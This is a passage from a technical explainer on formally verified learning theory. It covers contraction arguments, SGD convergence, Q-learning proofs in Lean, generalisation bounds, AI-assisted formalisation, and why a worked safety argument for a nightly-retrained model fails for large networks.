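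The update converges to the same fixed point from any start, but that fixed point depends on the reference point. Moving θ_ref by a distance d changes every step by ηλd, so by Mathlib's lemma the fixed point moves by at most ηλd/(1 − q). In the example with λ = 2, this bound is 2d. The loss f(θ) = −½θ², which has curvature −1, reaches the bound because its fixed point is at 2θ_ref. Developers often use the starting parameters as the reference point, and in that case a different start leads to a different result.

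The theorem also limits how far a single round of retraining can move the parameters. If training starts at θ_ref, the first step has length η‖∇f(θ_ref)‖. In the example with λ = 2, no later point is more than ‖∇f(θ_ref)‖/(λ − ρ) from θ_ref. This could support the claim that further training left the medicine chatbot's parameters within a distance r of their old values. If the gradient at the old parameters has length 0.5, r is 0.5. Repeated retraining needs a separate bound, because each new model may become the next reference point.

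This claim needs the curvature bounds to hold only within distance r of θ_ref. The updates never leave that ball, so Mathlib's version for subsets applies, even if the network's loss has no global L. But the bounds must still hold at every point of a ball in billions of dimensions, and measurements at a few checkpoints can't establish that.

### Changing one training example

The same calculation limits how much a model can depend on any single training example. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any possible test example by at most ε, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that minimising a regularised loss exactly is stable under certain conditions. Hardt and colleagues extended the idea to stochastic gradient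 descent, which stops before it reaches an exact minimum.

Their proof compares two runs on datasets of n examples that differ in one. At each step, both runs draw the same position in their datasets. With probability 1 − 1/n the examples there are identical, so both runs apply the same map and the distance between them shrinks. With probability 1/n the examples differ, and the two steps can push the runs apart by an extra 2ηG, where G is a bound on the gradient. If each example's penalised loss has curvature of at least m > 0, the expected distance D obeys

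Dₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηm)Dₖ + 2ηG/n.

This is the earlier error calculation with ε = 2ηG/n and 1 − q = ηm. However long training lasts, the expected distance is at most 2G/(mn), and the loss on any test example changes by at most 2G²/(mn) in expectation. With G = 1, m = 1 and 10,000 training examples, the bound on the loss change is 0.0002. Hardt and colleagues also proved that the same bound applies to the expected gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data from the same source.

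The theorem requires the curvature bounds to hold for each example separately and the step size to be at most 1 divided by the largest curvature. It also requires the algorithm to pull the parameters back into a bounded region after each step, because otherwise no finite G exists.

If the loss is convex but has no penalty, the bound grows with the sum of the step sizes. For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues assume a step size of at most c/t at step t, and their bound then grows roughly as T^(Lc/(Lc+1))/n over T steps. This bound is of little use for training with realistic step sizes. For L = 9, a step size of 0.1 at step 1,000 requires c = 100. With G = 1 and a million steps on a million examples, the bound is then about 0.99, but the theorem already assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1.

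*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) still gives these convex and non-convex bounds in its review of algorithmic stability. Other researchers have tried to use more information about the loss. According to *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), Kuzborskij and Lampert derived bounds in 2018 that depend on the data and on local curvature. In 2023 Lei proved a bound for weakly convex losses, which become convex with a large enough quadratic penalty. Lei's proof uses the minimum of the penalised loss as a function of the reference point, so the penalty is part of the analysis and need not be part of training.

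### Converging to the wrong model

The factor q depends on the curvature and the step size, and neither shows whether the fixed point is a good model. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − a)², where a is the value that best fits the training data. With θ_ref = 0, λ = 2 and η = 0.1, the update has q = 0.7 and its fixed point is a/3. If 0 is a safe setting and 3 a dangerous one, the update converges to the dangerous setting when a = 9 just as reliably as it converges to the safe one when a = 0.

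Suppose the company behind the medicine chatbot retrains it on a table in which someone has mixed up milligrams and micrograms. If the update is a contraction, every run approaches the same model regardless of its starting parameters, and that model may have learned the error. Starting from safer parameters therefore doesn't help.

Stability has the same limitation. It implies that one corrupted example can't change the expected loss much, but not that the loss was low to begin with or that most of the examples were correct.

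### Is weight decay strong enough?

The most common regularisation in language-model training is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. In the runs by Cai and colleagues, the weight decay coefficient λ was 0.1. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a sweep of six values from 0.00001 to 10, in which 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, 3.307. Much stronger decay increased the loss, to 3.497 at a value of 10.

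For plain gradient descent, weight decay gives the same update as the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². AdamW instead computes its scaled step from the loss without the penalty and shrinks all the parameters at the same rate, as *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) explains. The relevant curvature is therefore that of the preconditioned loss, plus λ. This is still an approximation, because AdamW keeps changing its scaling and carries momentum from one step to the next.

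Cai and colleagues found negative curvature in this combined measure, which includes the weight decay, so λ was smaller than ρ. To cancel the negative curvature in their simulations, they added a quadratic penalty with λ equal to the estimated ρ. That gives a factor of 1 at best, and a contraction needs a factor below 1.

The shortfall may be large. The edge-of-stability threshold for Adam given earlier is 38/η, or 38,000 for a step size of 0.001. If the largest curvature is at that threshold, a decay of 0.1 is enough only if the negative curvature is less than about three millionths of the positive curvature. Cai and colleagues found a much weaker limit of about a tenth.

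Estimates of the ratio also disagree. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* examined a 150-million-parameter language model trained without weight decay. With batches of 64 sequences, the negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned loss were as large as the positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were considerably larger. The paper suggests that this happens because some neurons almost never activate, so Adam's record of their recent gradients falls almost to zero, and dividing by it inflates the curvature. The two studies used different training set-ups and estimation methods, so it is unclear which ratio is more typical.

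There is little evidence about much larger models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. But the paper calls this result only indicative, because the details of the model's training are unknown. It also measured the ordinary curvature, without an optimiser's scaling.

Even with no negative curvature, weight decay would contract very slowly. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it contributes a factor of 0.9999 per step. In a direction where the loss is flat, fifty steps would reduce a difference by about 0.5%, compared with 99.5% in the earlier example. The multiplier 1/(1 − q) for lasting errors would be 10,000.

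*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied no decay to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, or to the output head, the layer that produces the predictions. If a token never appears in the training data, its input embedding has no effect on the loss. Without decay, two runs that start with different values for that embedding keep those different values, so the update as a whole cannot be a contraction.

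A developer who retrains an existing model could penalise changes from the old parameters much more strongly. This would make the guarantee easier to obtain, but the model couldn't change enough to learn much.

### The Bellman operator

Reinforcement learning has a contraction that doesn't depend on curvature. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each move earns a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

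The Bellman optimality operator takes a table W of guessed values and improves it:

(BW)(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ E W(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. To see why B is a contraction, suppose two tables differ by at most d in every state. Their averages over next states also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces this to γd. Taking the best action can't increase the difference. So B contracts with q = γ, if the distance between two tables is the largest difference in any state.

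Applying B repeatedly is called value iteration. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce any initial error to about 0.5% of its original size, as in the gradient example with λ = 2. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes about 527 rounds. Programs usually stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold in a round. But with γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, the final values can still be off by almost 1.

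#### Entropy and KL penalties

Regularisation in reinforcement learning often applies to the policy. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. A KL penalty charges it for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, and developers often use one when they train language models with rewards. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the maximum in the operator becomes

τ log Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

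where the sum runs over the actions and Q(s, a) is the expression in square brackets above. An entropy bonus gives the same formula without π_ref. If every Q(s, a) rises by d, the result rises by exactly d, and raising any Q(s, a) never lowers it. Changing each Q(s, a) by at most γd therefore changes the result by at most γd, so the regularised operator also contracts with factor γ.

Here the penalty changes the fixed point, but it isn't what makes the update a contraction. The best policy under a KL penalty picks each action with probability proportional to π_ref(a) exp(Q(s, a)/τ). An action that the reference policy never takes keeps probability zero, but a rare action can become common. Suppose there are two actions, and the reference policy takes the harmful one 0.1% of the time. If the reward makes that action's value 10τ higher than the other's, the new policy takes it about 96% of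 the time.

#### CertRL

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) proves in Rocq that the unregularised operator is a contraction and that value iteration converges to the optimal values. It also proves that the policy that always picks the best action according to those values is optimal.

Much of CertRL relies on a proof rule called contraction coinduction. Suppose a contraction F preserves order, so that raising its input never lowers its output. If x ≤ F(x), then applying F repeatedly gives x ≤ F(x) ≤ F(F(x)) and so on, so x is at most the fixed point. In CertRL, x is the table of values of some policy. Choosing the best action for one step can't lower any value in that table, so no policy can have higher values than the fixed point of B. With this rule, users don't have to argue about limits in each new proof.

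The second algorithm is policy iteration, which works out the values of the current policy, switches to the best action according to those values, and repeats. Vajjha and colleagues announce a convergence proof for this too, but their list of the library's contents includes only the policy improvement theorem, which shows that a switch never makes the policy worse. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) lists the same contents. The paper gives the rest of the argument in prose. There are finitely many policies, so the improvements must stop, and the values are then a fixed point of B and therefore optimal. The missing steps are easy, but someone who wants to cite a checked proof of convergence would need to look for that theorem in the code.

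CertRL assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and transition probabilities, and exact real numbers. It includes an example that satisfies these assumptions, a turtle on a five-by-five grid that, a quarter of the time, moves opposite to the direction it chose. The turtle gains points for stars and loses 10 for entering a red square. The theorems apply to this example, so they are not vacuous. If someone had typed +10 instead of −10, the theorems would still apply, and value iteration would converge to a policy that seeks out red squares.

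For a language model, a state could be the whole text so far. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, far too many to list in a table. So developers use neural networks to estimate values, and fitting a network to the new values at each round can undo the contraction. They also usually learn from samples, without knowing the transition probabilities, so each update is noisy. Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, proved a convergence theorem for noisy updates of a single number, a first step towards algorithms such as Q-learning.

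## How are checked lemmas joined into larger theorems about learning?

The descent lemma covers a single step with an exact gradient, whereas real training takes many steps with noisy gradients. A theorem about real training joins several lemmas, using the conclusion of one as a hypothesis of the next. A proof assistant accepts the join only if the conclusion and the hypothesis match exactly. Any hypothesis that no lemma supplies remains an assumption of the final theorem, for the user to establish.

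### Adding noise to the descent lemma

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the exact gradient with an estimate gₖ from a random batch of data:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖgₖ

The usual theory assumes that, given everything that has happened so far, the gradient estimate equals the true gradient on average and its expected squared distance from the true gradient is at most σ². The first assumption holds if the code draws each batch independently. It can fail if the code shuffles the data and works through it in order, because the earlier batches then determine which examples are left.

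The general inequality for f(y) still applies to the noisy step. Averaging it over the random batch cancels the noise in the slope term but not in the squared term, because the average of ‖gₖ‖² can be as large as ‖∇f(θₖ)‖² + σ². The result is

E[f(θₖ₊₁) | past] ≤ f(θₖ) − ηₖ(1 − Lηₖ/2)‖∇f(θₖ)‖² + Lηₖ²σ²/2.

This is the descent lemma with one extra term, Lηₖ²σ²/2. An unlucky batch can now raise the loss even when the step size is well below 2/L, so the inequality bounds only the average loss after each step. Extending the result to a single training run requires a theorem about random sequences.

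### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Robbins and Siegmund published such a theorem in 1971. It concerns non-negative random quantities Vₖ, aₖ, bₖ and cₖ, all known by step k, that satisfy

E[Vₖ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 + aₖ)Vₖ + bₖ − cₖ.

If the aₖ and the bₖ both have finite sums, then almost surely (with probability 1) Vₖ approaches a finite limit and the cₖ have a finite sum too. The noisy descent inequality already has this form:

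| Term | Value for SGD | Condition it has to meet | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vₖ | f(θₖ) − f_low | Never negative | The loss has a lower bound |
| aₖ | 0 | Finite sum | Nothing further |
| bₖ | Lηₖ²σ²/2 | Finite sum | The squared step sizes have a finite sum |
| cₖ | ηₖ(1 − Lηₖ/2)‖∇f(θₖ)‖² | Never negative | ηₖ is at most 2/L |

Because aₖ is zero here, the proof is a random version of the cancelling sum used for the noiseless lemma. It adds all the earlier c terms to Vₖ and subtracts all the earlier b terms. By the inequality, this total never rises on average. It also can't fall below minus the sum of the bₖ, so a standard theorem of probability shows that it converges almost surely. Since the sum of the c terms never decreases and Vₖ is never negative, the sum of the cₖ must be finite and Vₖ must converge as well.

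For example, if L = 10, σ² = 1 and ηₖ = 0.1/(k + 1), the squared step sizes add up to about 0.0164, so the noise terms add up to about 0.082 and the loss converges almost surely. Since ηₖ is never above 1/L, the sum of ηₖ‖∇f(θₖ)‖² is also finite. But the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the gradient has to come arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

The gradient norm also can't rise from ε to 2ε infinitely often, for any ε > 0. By L-smoothness, the parameters would have to move at least ε/L each time. Late in the run, the remaining sum of ηₖ‖∇f(θₖ)‖² is too small to allow that much movement, and the accumulated noise has nearly stopped changing. So the gradient tends to zero almost surely. If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, it converges to its minimum.

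The two conditions on the step sizes, an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, are called the Robbins–Monro conditions. They allow very slow schedules. In the example, the first million step sizes add up to only 1.44. A constant step size of 0.01 reaches that total in 144 steps.

### A constant step leaves a noise floor

With a constant step size, the bₖ have an infinite sum and the theorem no longer applies. Adding up the noisy inequality over T steps still gives a bound on averages. For η at most 1/L, the average expected squared gradient norm is at most

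2(f(θ₀) − f_low)/(ηT) + Lησ².

The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second does not. For L = 10, η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the second term is 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1. If the loss starts 5 above its lower bound, the first term also reaches 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and further training can at best halve the bound. A smaller step size reduces the second term but makes the first shrink more slowly.

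The floor reflects how the algorithm behaves, not only a weakness in the proof. On f(x) = 5x² with noise of variance 1 and the same step size, the average squared gradient settles at 0.0526, which is exactly what the bound gives if one keeps the factor 1 − Lη/2 instead of rounding it down to ½.

Both results still require an L, so the objections to the noiseless lemma apply to them too. Replacing the global L with a local bound is harder here because the bound must hold wherever the noise might move the parameters, not only along one known step.

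### Dvoretzky's theorem in Rocq

The theorem on noisy updates that Vajjha and colleagues proved in Rocq is Dvoretzky's, from 1956. It covers updates of the form

Xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Wₙ,

where Tₙ is the intended move and Wₙ is noise. The noise must average zero given the past, and its variances must have a finite sum. The intended move must bring the value closer to a target x*:

|Tₙ − x*| ≤ max(αₙ, (1 + βₙ)|Xₙ − x*| − γₙ).

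Here αₙ tends to zero. The βₙ allow moves to overshoot slightly and have a finite sum, while the γₙ measure progress and have an infinite sum. Under these conditions Xₙ converges to x* almost surely. A simple example is the running average of a series of measurements, with the true mean as x*.

Vajjha and colleagues also checked a version in which αₙ, βₙ and γₙ are random. They dropped a technical assumption made in Dvoretzky's later paper because the proof never used it. Both versions are about a single real number, so they cover SGD only for a model with one parameter.

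### Q-learning and temporal-difference learning in Lean

In Q-learning, the agent learns from experience and keeps a table Q with an estimated value for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next value is 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The observed target is 1 + 9 = 10, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.5. This is a noisy version of the Bellman update, with one observed next state in place of the average.

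Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the values of a fixed policy in a similar way. Its linear form estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of given features of that state, and learns the weights.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that Q-learning converges almost surely to the optimal values and that linear TD converges almost surely to a fixed set of weights known as the TD fixed point. The proof covers Markovian samples, meaning the agent learns from states in the order it visits them. Some published proofs in this field have been flawed. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum withdraws a major result, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first.

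#### How the proof fits together

1. If the agent can get from every state to every other, and its returns to a state don't follow a fixed rhythm, then some power of the matrix of transition probabilities is a contraction on probability distributions. Banach's theorem, from Mathlib, gives a unique long-run distribution over states, which the agent approaches at a geometric rate.
2. Averaging the update over this distribution gives a noiseless update, whose fixed point is the target.
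3. A function φ takes the place of the loss. It has to measure something like squared distance from the target, satisfy the smoothness inequality and shrink under the averaged update.
4. The smoothness inequality then gives E[φₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 − C₁αₙ)φₙ + C₂αₙ², once αₙ is small enough.
5. This is the Robbins–Siegmund form, and it follows that φₙ tends to zero almost surely.

For linear TD, φ is half the ordinary squared distance. Q-learning needs a different choice because the Bellman operator contracts in the largest difference between corresponding entries, which isn't a smooth distance. Zhang replaces it with a p-norm, which is smooth and approaches the largest difference as p grows. The required p can be very large. With 100 state-action pairs that the agent visits equally often and γ = 0.9, the averaged update contracts by a factor of only 0.999, and p has to exceed about 4,600. This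 doesn't weaken the theorem, because the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

Markovian samples complicate step 4 because the next state depends on the current one, so the noise doesn't average to zero given the past. Zhang groups the updates into blocks and treats each block as one large update. The noise over a block splits into a part that averages to zero given the past and a remainder small enough to include in the bₖ. Steps 4 and 5 then prove convergence at the ends of the blocks, and a further inequality covers the updates in between.

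Some steps in joining lemmas look trivial on paper but needed long proofs in Lean. One formula, for the expected update given the state at the start of a block, took roughly 1,000 lines, about a tenth of the project. Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, and Zhang had to connect that definition to the ordinary calculation with transition probabilities.

#### What the theorem covers

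The sets of states and actions must be finite, and the agent must follow a fixed policy while it learns. The step size must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. This range is narrower than the Robbins–Monro conditions allow, and Zhang attributes the difference to the proof technique. With independent samples, the Lean theorems allow any step sizes that meet those conditions. Linear TD also requires that no feature be a combination of the others.

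The fixed policy excludes a common way of running Q-learning, in which the agent uses its current table to choose actions. Zhang expects both this case and policy gradient methods to require major changes to the framework. Policy gradient methods matter for language models because developers who train them with rewards mostly use these methods.

The Lean library also contains only a special case of Robbins–Siegmund, in which cₖ is a fixed fraction of Vₖ. This would cover SGD under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, but not SGD on a general non-convex loss, where the gradient can vanish while the loss is still high.

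The result still goes well beyond Dvoretzky's theorem. According to Zhang, that theorem can't handle linear TD. It easily proves convergence for an older form of Q-learning, in which each table entry has its own step-size schedule. Applying it to the modern form would first require a proof that the step sizes for every entry sum to infinity, which is hard to formalise.

### Generalisation bounds

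Convergence theorems are about where training ends up. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples, if both come from the same source. The stability theorem of Hardt and colleagues gives one such bound. Other bounds depend on how rich the set of possible models is, since a richer set is more likely to contain a model that fits the training data by luck.

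Rademacher complexity measures this richness. Attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of the n training examples, and find the model in the set whose losses best match the signs. The complexity R is the average quality of that match. In the standard theorem, for losses between 0 and 1, every model in the set satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. The theorem holds however the developer found the model, so it needs no assumption about the optimiser. Its weakness is R. If a set of classifiers can fit any labelling of the training examples, R for their error rate is ½ and the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

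Sonoda and colleagues formalised a bound based on Rademacher complexity in 2025, in a Lean library called FoML. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, object that such bounds are loose because they count every model in the set, including those far from the best one. Their own library, of about 30,000 lines, counts only models near the best one. It applies the method to regression, where each observation is a true function's value plus Gaussian noise and the learner picks the function with the smallest squared error. The chain has four main links:

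- A covering number counts how many balls of radius ε it takes to cover the set of models. For a ball of radius R in r dimensions, the count is at most (1 + 2R/ε)ʳ.
- Dudley's theorem converts these counts into a limit on how well the models within distance δ of the true function can match random noise.
- That limit determines a critical radius δ*, the scale below which the learner can't reliably tell the true function from noise.
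- A concentration theorem shows that the noise in an actual dataset is rarely much worse than average. For any t ≥ δ*, the squared error is then at most 16tδ*, except with probability at most exp(−ntδ*/(2σ²)).

For linear regression with r independent features, the final bound is C₁σ²r/n. Quadrupling the amount of data, n, cuts this bound to a quarter, whereas it would only halve a bound that shrinks as 1/√n. The bounded error is the distance between the estimate and the true function at the training inputs. For new inputs, the paper refers to a textbook corollary that is not on its list of main formalised results.

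#### Gaps in the textbooks

The Lean proofs needed hypotheses that standard textbooks usually omit. For instance, the master error bound in the last link assumes that certain suprema over the nearby models have finite expectations and that the set of models at a given distance isn't empty. These conditions matter more in Lean than on paper because Lean assigns the value 0 to the integral of a non-integrable function. Without them, a theorem could "bound" a complexity that is zero only by convention. Textbook versions of Dudley's theorem also tend to skip integrability or leave the constant unspecified, while the Lean version gives a constant of 12√2.

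One of the new formal statements, the theorem on linear regression, is weaker than intended. As printed, it puts "there exist C₁ and C₂" after the dataset, its size and the estimator, so the constants may depend on all three. For any estimator, even one that always predicts a million, some C₁ is then large enough to make the inequality true. The intended theorem uses the same constants for every dataset. The explicit constants in the master error bound suggest that the existing proof could establish this, but the statement would have to introduce C₁ and C₂ first.

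### How AI systems have changed the cost

The regression library took about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agent proved about 15% of the results alone, about 30% from a sketch and about 40% only when given a full proof in ordinary language, and that a person had to intervene in the remaining 15%. With loose instructions, the agent failed at the first attempt about 70% of the time. With a written specification that included the exact statement, the relevant lemmas and a step-by-step plan, it failed about 15% of the time.

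Three false intermediate statements survived several rounds of the agent's own review. The agent could not prove them, so it left "sorry" in place of the proofs and proposed larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The kernel keeps false statements like these out of a library because they cannot have a complete proof, but it does not detect a true statement that is weaker than intended, such as the one with the movable constants.

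In November 2025 Zhang thought that language models couldn't complete the Q-learning project alone, mainly because they couldn't reliably turn theorems into formal statements. But the models still helped substantially, and Zhang, who started with no knowledge of Lean, finished in three months of part-time work.

By August 2026, the pipeline in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* was producing formal statements as well as proofs. It searches numerically for the best step sizes, then uses a language model to find a general formula and a proof, and an agent to write both in Lean. People approve each stage and confirm that the formal statements match the paper's claims. The pipeline ran from a laptop and used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through a $200-a-month subscription.

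The 7,384 lines of Lean from this pipeline cover a new method that the paper calls lemniscate acceleration. After N gradient steps on an L-smooth convex loss, it guarantees

‖∇f(θ_N)‖² ≤ 47.3 L²‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(N + 1)⁴.

The best earlier guarantee had 64 in place of 47.3, with nearly the same denominator. So the pipeline found the theorem as well as checking it, but it did so in a field where numerical search can find good methods and their certificates automatically. No such search is available for non-convex training with noisy gradients at the scale of a neural network.

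*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests a narrower skill, filling in missing steps of a proof. It divides existing Lean proofs, from FoML and from the optimisation library of Li and colleagues, into 4,937 small problems. Its example uses the descent lemma and leaves the four steps of the proof as "sorry" for a language model to fill in. The original proof is one line long in 3,924 of the problems, and 2,049 require the model to find relevant lemmas elsewhere.

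The provers tested did much worse on problems with longer proofs. Writing out a long chain of reasoning first didn't raise the success rate and often wasted computation. Training a prover on its own successful proofs helped. These results are from October 2025 and models such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so current systems can probably do better.

### How far each result is from a language model

| Result | Learner covered | Main hypotheses | Distance from a large language model |
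|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with shrinking steps (prose derivation above) | Any model trained by plain SGD | L-smooth loss with a lower bound; unbiased noise of bounded variance; Robbins–Monro steps | Often no global L; AdamW instead of SGD; runs of fixed length |
| Dvoretzky's theorem, Vajjha and colleagues | A noisy update of one number | Noise with finite total variance; intended moves approach a fixed target, which can be unknown | Billions of parameters |
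| Q-learning, Zhang | A table of values | Finite states and actions; fixed policy; steps of 1/(t + 2)^ν | Too many texts for a table; the policy changes during training |
| Linear TD, Zhang | A weighted sum of given features | As for Q-learning, plus independent features | The network learns its own features |
| Rademacher bound, Sonoda and colleagues | Any model from a fixed set | Independent examples; bounded loss; low complexity | Complexity is too high if the network can fit arbitrary labels |
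| Regression bound, Zhang and colleagues | Least-squares linear regression | Linear true function; Gaussian noise; exact minimiser | Non-linear model; training stops short of an exact minimum |
| Lemniscate acceleration, *A Domain-Specific Harness* | A gradient method with preset steps | Convex, L-smooth loss; exact gradients | Negative curvature; random batches |

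## What happens when checked lemmas are assembled into a safety argument?

A safety argument combines theorems about training with measurements and assumptions about a particular system. The conclusion can fail even if every theorem is correct, because a hypothesis is false or because two hypotheses can't both be true. The worked argument below illustrates this. It does not come from a published paper, and no proof assistant has checked it.

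### A model retrained every night

Suppose the company behind the medicine chatbot also runs a smaller model that scores each question, and the company passes every question that scores 0.5 or more to a pharmacist. Auditors tested the model with parameters θ₀ on a set of questions and approved the resulting decisions. The company now retrains the model every night on that day's data and wants to claim that the approved decisions will stay the same.

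To limit the drift, the company adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to each night's loss f. The reference point is always the audited model, never the previous night's. Each night starts from the parameters the last one left, and each step is

T(θ) = θ − η[∇f(θ) + λ(θ − θ₀)].

We assume that the curvature of f lies between −ρ and L, that λ > ρ, and that η ≤ 1/(L + λ). The step is then a contraction with factor q = 1 − ημ, where μ = λ − ρ. We also assume that the gradient of f at θ₀ has length at most G.

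The earlier bound for a single round of retraining keeps the parameters within G/μ of θ₀. The claim is that the same limit holds over any number of nights. The penalty has no pull at θ₀ itself, so a step from there has length at most ηG. Now take any θ within G/μ of θ₀. After one step,

‖T(θ) − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖T(θ) − T(θ₀)‖ + ‖T(θ₀) − θ₀‖ ≤ (1 − ημ)G/μ + ηG = G/μ.

The new point is still inside the ball, and by induction every later point is too. The data can change from night to night, or even from step to step, as long as every loss satisfies the same bounds.

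With μ = 1 and G = 0.5, the radius is 0.5. If η = 0.1, the parameters are at most 0.05 from θ₀ after one step, 0.095 after two and 0.136 after three. The bound approaches 0.5 without reaching it.

The last step goes from parameters to decisions. Suppose the score of an audited question changes by at most K = 0.1 per unit of parameter distance. Scores then move by at most 0.05. A question that scored 0.58 in the audit was 0.08 above the threshold, so it still scores at least 0.53 and the company still passes it on. A question that scored 0.52 could drop to 0.47, so the argument doesn't show whether the company would still pass it on.

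### What the argument assumes

| Statement | Status | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is an exact gradient step on the loss plus the penalty | Measurable in part, from the code and logs | False: developers use AdamW, random batches and rounded numbers |
| The reference point is always θ₀ | Measurable | Can hold |
| The curvature is at least −ρ throughout the ball, and λ > ρ | Assumed; measurements cover only sampled points | False at the usual penalty strengths |
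| The curvature is at most L throughout the ball, and η ≤ 1/(L + λ) | Assumed, for the same reason | Often false at the usual step sizes |
| The gradient at θ₀ is at most G every night | Measurable before each night's training; assumed for future nights | Can hold |
| The step contracts with q = 1 − ημ | Proved from the rows above | Unsupported, since the rows above fail |
| The parameters stay within G/μ | Proved from the rows above, if training starts at θ₀ | Unsupported, but measurable |
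| Scores change by at most K per unit of distance | Assumed; tests can only show that K is too small | Unknown |
| The audited decision had a margin of 0.08 | Measured in the audit | Can hold |
| The approved decisions were right, and the audited questions resemble real ones | Assumed | Assumed |

A proof assistant could check the two proved rows and the arithmetic that follows from them, but it would not change the other rows.

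Some assumptions can be checked routinely. The company can compute the gradient at θ₀ before each night's training and cancel the run if it is too large. With random batches, it would have to do this for every batch. Rounding errors of up to ε per step add ε/(ημ) to the radius, as in the earlier error bound, so ε = 0.001 increases the radius from 0.5 to 0.51.

The company can also measure the distance from θ₀ each morning and discard any model that has left the ball. This works with any optimiser and needs no curvature bound. For the audited questions, it is even simpler to ask them again. The theorem is useful only for questions nobody has tested, and only if K holds for them too. If it does, any model in the ball makes the same decision as θ₀ on every question where θ₀ has a margin above 0.05.

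### How it fails for a large network

The curvature hypothesis fails first. Suppose a model has one parameter, with θ₀ = 0 and the loss f(θ) = −½θ² − ½θ every night. Its curvature is −1 and its gradient at θ₀ has length 0.5. With λ = 2, the parameter approaches 0.5, which is exactly the limit the theorem sets. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is weaker than the negative curvature, and each step multiplies θ by 1.05 and adds 0.05. The parameter passes 0.5 at the ninth step and reaches about 10.5 after fifty. With K = 0.1, scores could then change by more than 1, so no margin protects any decision. Cai and colleagues' language models did not satisfy the hypothesis either, because their weight decay was smaller than ρ.

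The argument fails for AdamW even where the curvature is harmless. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient, so its first step moves almost every parameter by about η, however small the gradient is, and the bound G does not limit the step's length. For a billion parameters and η = 0.00001, that length is 0.00001 × √10⁹, or about 0.32. A second step in the same direction takes the model about 0.63 from its starting point, which is outside the ball.

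*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) proves that the steps of regularised gradient descent shrink geometrically, which limits how far a neural network's parameters can move from their starting values. The result requires a wide enough network and holds with high probability over random starting parameters, so it does not directly apply to the nightly model, which starts from trained ones.

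The link to decisions is also weaker for a model that writes text. A chatbot makes a decision at every token, so a 200-token answer needs a sufficient margin at all 200 tokens. If one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too.

### Hypotheses that contradict one another

Assuming that the gradient of the penalised loss has length at most G everywhere, not only at θ₀, would make the theorem vacuous. If the penalised loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction, its gradient at distance d from the minimum has length at least μd. With μ = 1 and G = 0.5, the two assumptions conflict at every point more than 0.5 from the minimum.

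This mistake is common in published work. *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption* (2018) points out that the classical analysis of SGD assumes bounded gradients, an assumption that is false for strongly convex losses. *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2025) still calls this a common misconception and lists several papers that make the mistake, most of them on federated learning, where many devices train a model together. Strong convexity and bounded gradients can both hold in a bounded region, as in Hardt and colleagues' stability theorem.

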